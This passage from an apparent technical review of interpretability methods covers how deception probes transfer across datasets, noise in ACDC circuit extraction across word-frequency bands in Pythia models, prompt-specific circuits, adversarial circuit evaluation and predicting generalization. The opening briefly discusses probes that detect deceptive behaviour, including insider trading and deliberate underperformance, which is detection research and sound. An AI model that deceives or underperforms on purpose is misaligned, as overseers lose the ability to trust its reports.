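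Choosing those components required labelled examples from the target dataset, so the role-play data contained a transferable direction but was not enough to identify it. The components the original probe relied on most did not help. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model read the examples at the extremes of each component and judge which components looked general. This selection used no target data and reached 0.88 on insider trading but only 0.66 on underperformance.

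The search chose components separately for each target, and it chose only five of them for more than one target. This is good evidence that a failed transfer can be a failure of identification, but much weaker evidence that one direction would work for all kinds of deception.

### Pool to fit, separate to test

Training a separate probe on each dataset is most useful before pooling the datasets. If each probe is then tested on all the other datasets, an AUROC well below 0.5 suggests that a feature reverses between datasets or that the datasets follow different labelling rules. Pooling can help with a reversed feature, as with negation, because the feature predicts the label less well in the combined data. If the labelling rules conflict, it helps to decide what the probe should detect before pooling, since otherwise the probe can score well on both datasets but track neither concept.

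To check whether two probes detect the same thing, a researcher should correlate their scores on the same inputs and ignore the cosine similarity between their weights. If both probes already exist, this needs no labels. The inputs should include some from each probe's own dataset, because probes that agree on one distribution can disagree on another.

The evidence favours fitting the final probe on a small, equal number of examples from each of many datasets. These can include a few datasets in which a specific rival feature's usual correlation with the label is reversed. Testing the probe then requires whole datasets that were left out of the fit, ideally from a new kind of task.

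The test should also apply the threshold from training to the new dataset, because AUROC doesn't measure whether a threshold transfers. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on all tasks but one and tested them on the remaining task. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and the 80th percentile across tasks and runs was 69%. A method designed to keep this rate below 30% on new tasks reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

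## Circuits extracted under different input conditions

Two circuits extracted from the same kind of input can have largely different edges, just as two probes trained separately can have very different weights and still give nearly the same scores. A researcher who extracts one circuit per environment will therefore find differences between environments even if the model treats them all alike.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference between circuits comes from the environments. They kept the task fixed and varied only how often the prompts' words appeared in the model's training data.

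### One task at four word frequencies

In the copying task, each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should answer with the target. The rule is the same for rare and common words.

The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its five conditions were four word-frequency bands and a control that sampled from all four in proportion to how common each word is. For each condition, the researchers made three independent draws of 1,500 prompts and extracted one circuit per model from each draw, which gave 75 circuits.

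The main extraction method, ACDC, goes through the model's edges and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. To delete an edge, it replaces the activation the edge carries with the activation from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. Each model's threshold came from the control condition and was the same for every band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues divided the full range of frequencies into five bands, a compromise between keeping the bands narrow and keeping enough words in each. The most common word in a band was at most about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest, and every band held at least 821 words. Four bands would have raised that ratio to 4.7, and six would have left only 513 words in the smallest band.

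Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalized, so the researchers then kept only lowercase words and matched word lengths across bands. This left 703 words in each of four bands but only 97 in the rarest. Matching the other bands to the rarest would have left them with far fewer than 703 words, so the researchers excluded it from the main analysis. Without it, the typical word frequency in the most common band was about 42 times that in the rarest remaining band, down from about 145 times with all five bands. A separate analysis of the excluded band, without length matching, gave similar results.

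### Noise within one environment

The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. The last column below shows the mismatch (1 minus the overlap) within a band divided by the mismatch between bands.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Difference | Mismatch within a band, relative to between bands |
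|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 | 86% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 | 97% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 | 98% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 | 97% |

In the largest model, a circuit extracted from rare words and one extracted from common words overlap by about 0.37, while two circuits extracted from the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model has two mechanisms.

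The difference between bands is still statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps. Detecting a difference this small with 80% power takes two to five draws per band, depending on the model. With three draws, power was 69% for the 1B model and at least 89% for the others. A single comparison is unreliable because a random pair of circuits from the same band overlaps more than a random pair from different bands only 65% to 85% of the time.

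Repeated draws within each environment are needed to estimate the noise before environments can be compared. Fifteen extractions per model provide that estimate if they are divided into five conditions with three draws each, but not if they are spread over fifteen conditions with one draw each.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute much of the noise to redundancy. If a model can pass the same information along several routes, deleting any one has little effect, so ACDC can delete some and keep the rest. Small differences in the prompts can then determine which routes it keeps.

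Sampling noise may also explain some of the fall in overlap as models get larger. ACDC used only the first batch of training prompts, which held 256 prompts for the two smallest models but 64 for the largest. This difference in sample size can't explain the fall from 0.795 to 0.589 between the 70M and 160M models, which both used 256.

Estimating each edge's importance from gradients, a common alternative to ACDC, is also noisy. A 2025 analysis by Méloux and others, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that these scores vary widely across inputs. The choice of corrupted prompts and the measure of success also changed which components the methods found.

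### Whether circuits transfer between bands

Two circuits with different edges may still perform the same function. To test this, the researchers started from the edges that all five conditions share and added the edges specific to one band. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the other bands. The average gain on the other bands was 81% of the gain on that band in the 70M model and 93% to 97% in the other models.

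The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but its figures suggest that the test added other edges too. In all five models, the gain on the circuit's own band equals the gap between the shared edges and the full circuit to three decimal places. Adding all the circuit's remaining edges, including those found in two, three or four conditions, would give exactly this result. The percentages are therefore good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weak evidence about edges found in only one band.

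The averages also hide an asymmetry. The next table gives the average reported accuracy for the two rarer bands and for the two more common ones. "Own circuits" means that each circuit was run on the band it came from.

| Model | Rarer words, own circuits | Rarer words, circuits from common words | Common words, own circuits | Common words, circuits from rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 29.6% | 29.3% | 48.3% | 43.1% |
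| 160M | 90.1% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| 410M | 96.1% | 91.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 1B | 92.0% | 83.4% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| 1.4B | 82.9% | 71.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |

In the four larger models, circuits extracted from common words score 4 to 11 points lower on rarer words than circuits extracted from those rarer words. Circuits from rarer words lose at most 2 points on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size. In the largest model, the circuits for the rarest of the four frequency bands have about 2,570 edges, compared with 2,020 for the most common, and the two share many edges. Rare words seem to need a larger part of the same mechanism rather than a separate one. But a researcher who extracted a circuit only from common words would overestimate how well it works on rarer ones.

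### How small a difference the tests could detect

The transfer test had 80% power to detect an average own-band advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. The measured advantage was 0.016 to 0.029 and was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute the advantage to their method of deleting edges, because it disappears when they set deleted activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from corrupted prompts.

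That argument is weak for the three largest models, because setting activations to zero reduces their accuracy to below 1% and leaves almost nothing to compare. A third method replaces each deleted activation with its average over corrupted prompts. With this method, the own-band advantage was not significant in any model, but in the three largest it was 0.05 to 0.07, two to four times as large as in the original test. The estimates were also noisier, and their baseline was close to zero. These results can't rule out a small frequency-specific effect.

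The researchers also swapped activations between prompts. They took the activation at the last position of a prompt from one band, put it into a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and this rate differed by at most 0.004 between swaps within a band and swaps across bands.

This agrees with the transfer results but adds little to them. In the three smallest models, the swap was after the last layer, where the activation at that position completely determines the prediction, so the first prompt's answer would carry over however the model had computed it. In the other two models, only two layers remained after the swap.

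A control experiment gives better evidence that the method can detect separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorized table after the other. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads, which move information between positions, broke only the copying, and disabling the feedforward blocks, which process each position separately, broke only the memorized rule.

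The same extraction and transfer tests detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a deep difference between mechanisms. The six models were selected because their two routes separated cleanly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect a partial difference.

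Transfer results were similar in a second task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a noun. Band-specific edges helped other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own, and the own-band advantage was significant only in the 410M model, at 0.019. In four of the five models, transfer from rarer to more common words was no longer easier than the reverse, so that asymmetry is not a general effect of frequency. Fine bands caused problems in this task too, because the rarest band had no usable nouns and the most common had only 46 singular–plural pairs, too few for length matching.

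### Correlations pooled across models

Overlap and circuit size do not reliably predict how well a circuit works, so transfer tests are still needed. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked 80 pairs of measures, each with one measure of structure and one of performance. In 47 pairs, a correlation across all five models reversed or disappeared within individual models.

The share of edges common to all conditions and the relative size of the circuit correlated at 0.96 across all models, but at an average of only 0.01 within a model. Both tend to be lower in larger models, which produces the pooled correlation even if neither predicts the other within one model. The choice of model explained 92% of the variance in circuit accuracy, compared with 3% for the frequency band.

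The groups that caused the reversals were models, but pooling environments can also reverse a correlation if their averages differ. Some of the 47 reversals may also be due to chance. With 12 to 15 circuits per model, a correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so a weak one can easily change sign.

### Strict intersection and majority rules

One way to find the stable part of a circuit is to keep only the edges that appear in every environment. In the copying task, these edges recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 70M model, but only 14% in the 1.4B model. Keeping edges that appeared in at least three of the five environments closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M.

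The strict rule fails because extraction is noisy. Suppose an edge matters in every condition, and each extraction finds it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The edge appears in all five conditions with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and in all of twenty with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The table compares this edge with an incidental one that each extraction includes with probability 0.2.

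| Rule | Important edge kept | Incidental edge kept |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 conditions | 59% | 0.03% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 99% | 6% |
| All 20 conditions | 12% | almost never |
| At least 11 of 20 | almost always | 0.06% |

Adding environments removes important edges under the strict rule, even if the mechanism never changes, but separates important edges from incidental ones more clearly under the majority rule. In the largest model, 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions of a single draw, but only 15% did so in all three draws.

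ICP's intersection of passing sets can grow as environments are added, but an intersection of extracted circuits can only stay the same or shrink.

Majority rules can omit a necessary step when edges can replace each other. Suppose three edges do the same job and each extraction keeps one of them at random. The chance that none of the three appears in a majority of the circuits is 37% with five conditions and 89% with twenty. The aggregated circuit would then lack that step, although every individual circuit included it. Researchers therefore need to measure the accuracy of the aggregated circuit itself.

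When testing a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that contributes at least one edge to it. The strict core of the 1.4B model has an accuracy of 97% when measured this way, but only 12% with just the selected edges. A circuit can therefore pass an invariance test in every environment because the test restores edges the circuit lacks.

### Prompt formats that change the signals

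Changing a prompt's structure can affect the extracted circuit more than changing only the frequency of its words. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Their prompts had 15 wordings and two name orders, with the correct name either first or second.

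The ACC++ method traces a separate circuit for each prompt. For each attention head in the trace, it looks for the signals from earlier components that made the head attend where it did, and records the direction in activation space that carried each one. The researchers then grouped the circuits by how many of these signals they shared.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters based on wording. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these groups "prompt families". The right way to divide the prompts depended on the model. Testing GPT-2 Small on fifteen wordings with one name order would miss its main source of variation, and testing Pythia-160M on one wording with two name orders would miss much of its variation.

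One attention head in GPT-2 shows how the two clusters differ. It helps copy the correct name to the output in both name orders, but it receives different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. An edge-level circuit could include the same head and connections in both cases and so not show this difference.

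Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern in a multilingual model. Circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.88, but this is based on only six pairs of languages.

Extraction noise probably does not explain these clusters, because they match templates the researchers had defined beforehand. But the frequency study shows that circuits can differ reliably in structure without differing in performance, and Franco and colleagues did not run the circuits from one cluster on prompts from another. A language model wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals, and in GPT-2 only 63% of signals had a description that fitted their strongest examples reliably better than random examples. The circuits came only from prompts that the model answered correctly, which could distort the comparison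 if accuracy differs between templates.

### Failures within a single task

A circuit can also fail on particular inputs from the task it was built for. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits, each on a million pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was the input, and the other supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. They measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two match.

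| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst pair for the first task used an ordinary sentence about Sean giving someone a basketball. The full model correctly predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit predicted "them". The circuit for years was more robust, and its top answer matched the model's even on the ten worst pairs.

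These averages are high partly because the researchers paired prompts at random, whereas the original studies used pairs that matched in details such as the place and the object. With matched pairs, the average for the first task fell from 5.15 to 0.59, but the worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. A circuit's score therefore depends on the distribution of the second prompt as well as the first, and a description of an environment should specify both.

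Some of the failures may have a common cause. Six of the ten worst pairs for the first task involved a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The ten pairs are weak evidence for this, because four of the six use the same sentence. Treating each object as an environment would be an easy way to test the idea.

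They also calculate how many random inputs are needed to put an upper limit on the failures. As with environments, 59 are enough for a rough limit, because the largest divergence among them is above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. That limit may be far too high, since it depends on the single worst input. A tighter limit, based on the sample's 96th percentile, takes 1,282 inputs. The million pairs in the study came from 1,000 prompts of each kind, so the researchers cautiously count them as 1,000 independent samples.

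### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

If stable internal mechanisms lead to stable behaviour, researchers should be able to predict from a model's internals where it will fail. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Sun (2025) found that models that use consistent circuits across variants of an input also generalize better to longer inputs and new combinations. In the frequency study, by contrast, the overlap between two circuits was almost unrelated to how well they transferred within a model. Both findings can hold, because Sun predicted the behaviour of the whole model and the frequency study measured the performance of extracted circuits. Sun did not test whether the differences between circuits had any functional effect.

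*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a competition to test such predictions on hard mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and a type of change to it, such as new numbers, and must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The paper cites Huang and others (2025) among earlier attempts to identify generalization from internal circuitry.

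The organizers tested two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, with a reported uncertainty of 7.5 points, so it was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, with a reported uncertainty of 10 points.

The planned final test has about 240 cases, but they come from only 30 problems and about eight models, so it will give a less precise estimate than 240 independent cases would. Štefánik and colleagues also plan to leave out cases where the model's robustness is unclear, which will probably make the task easier than predicting failures in ordinary use.
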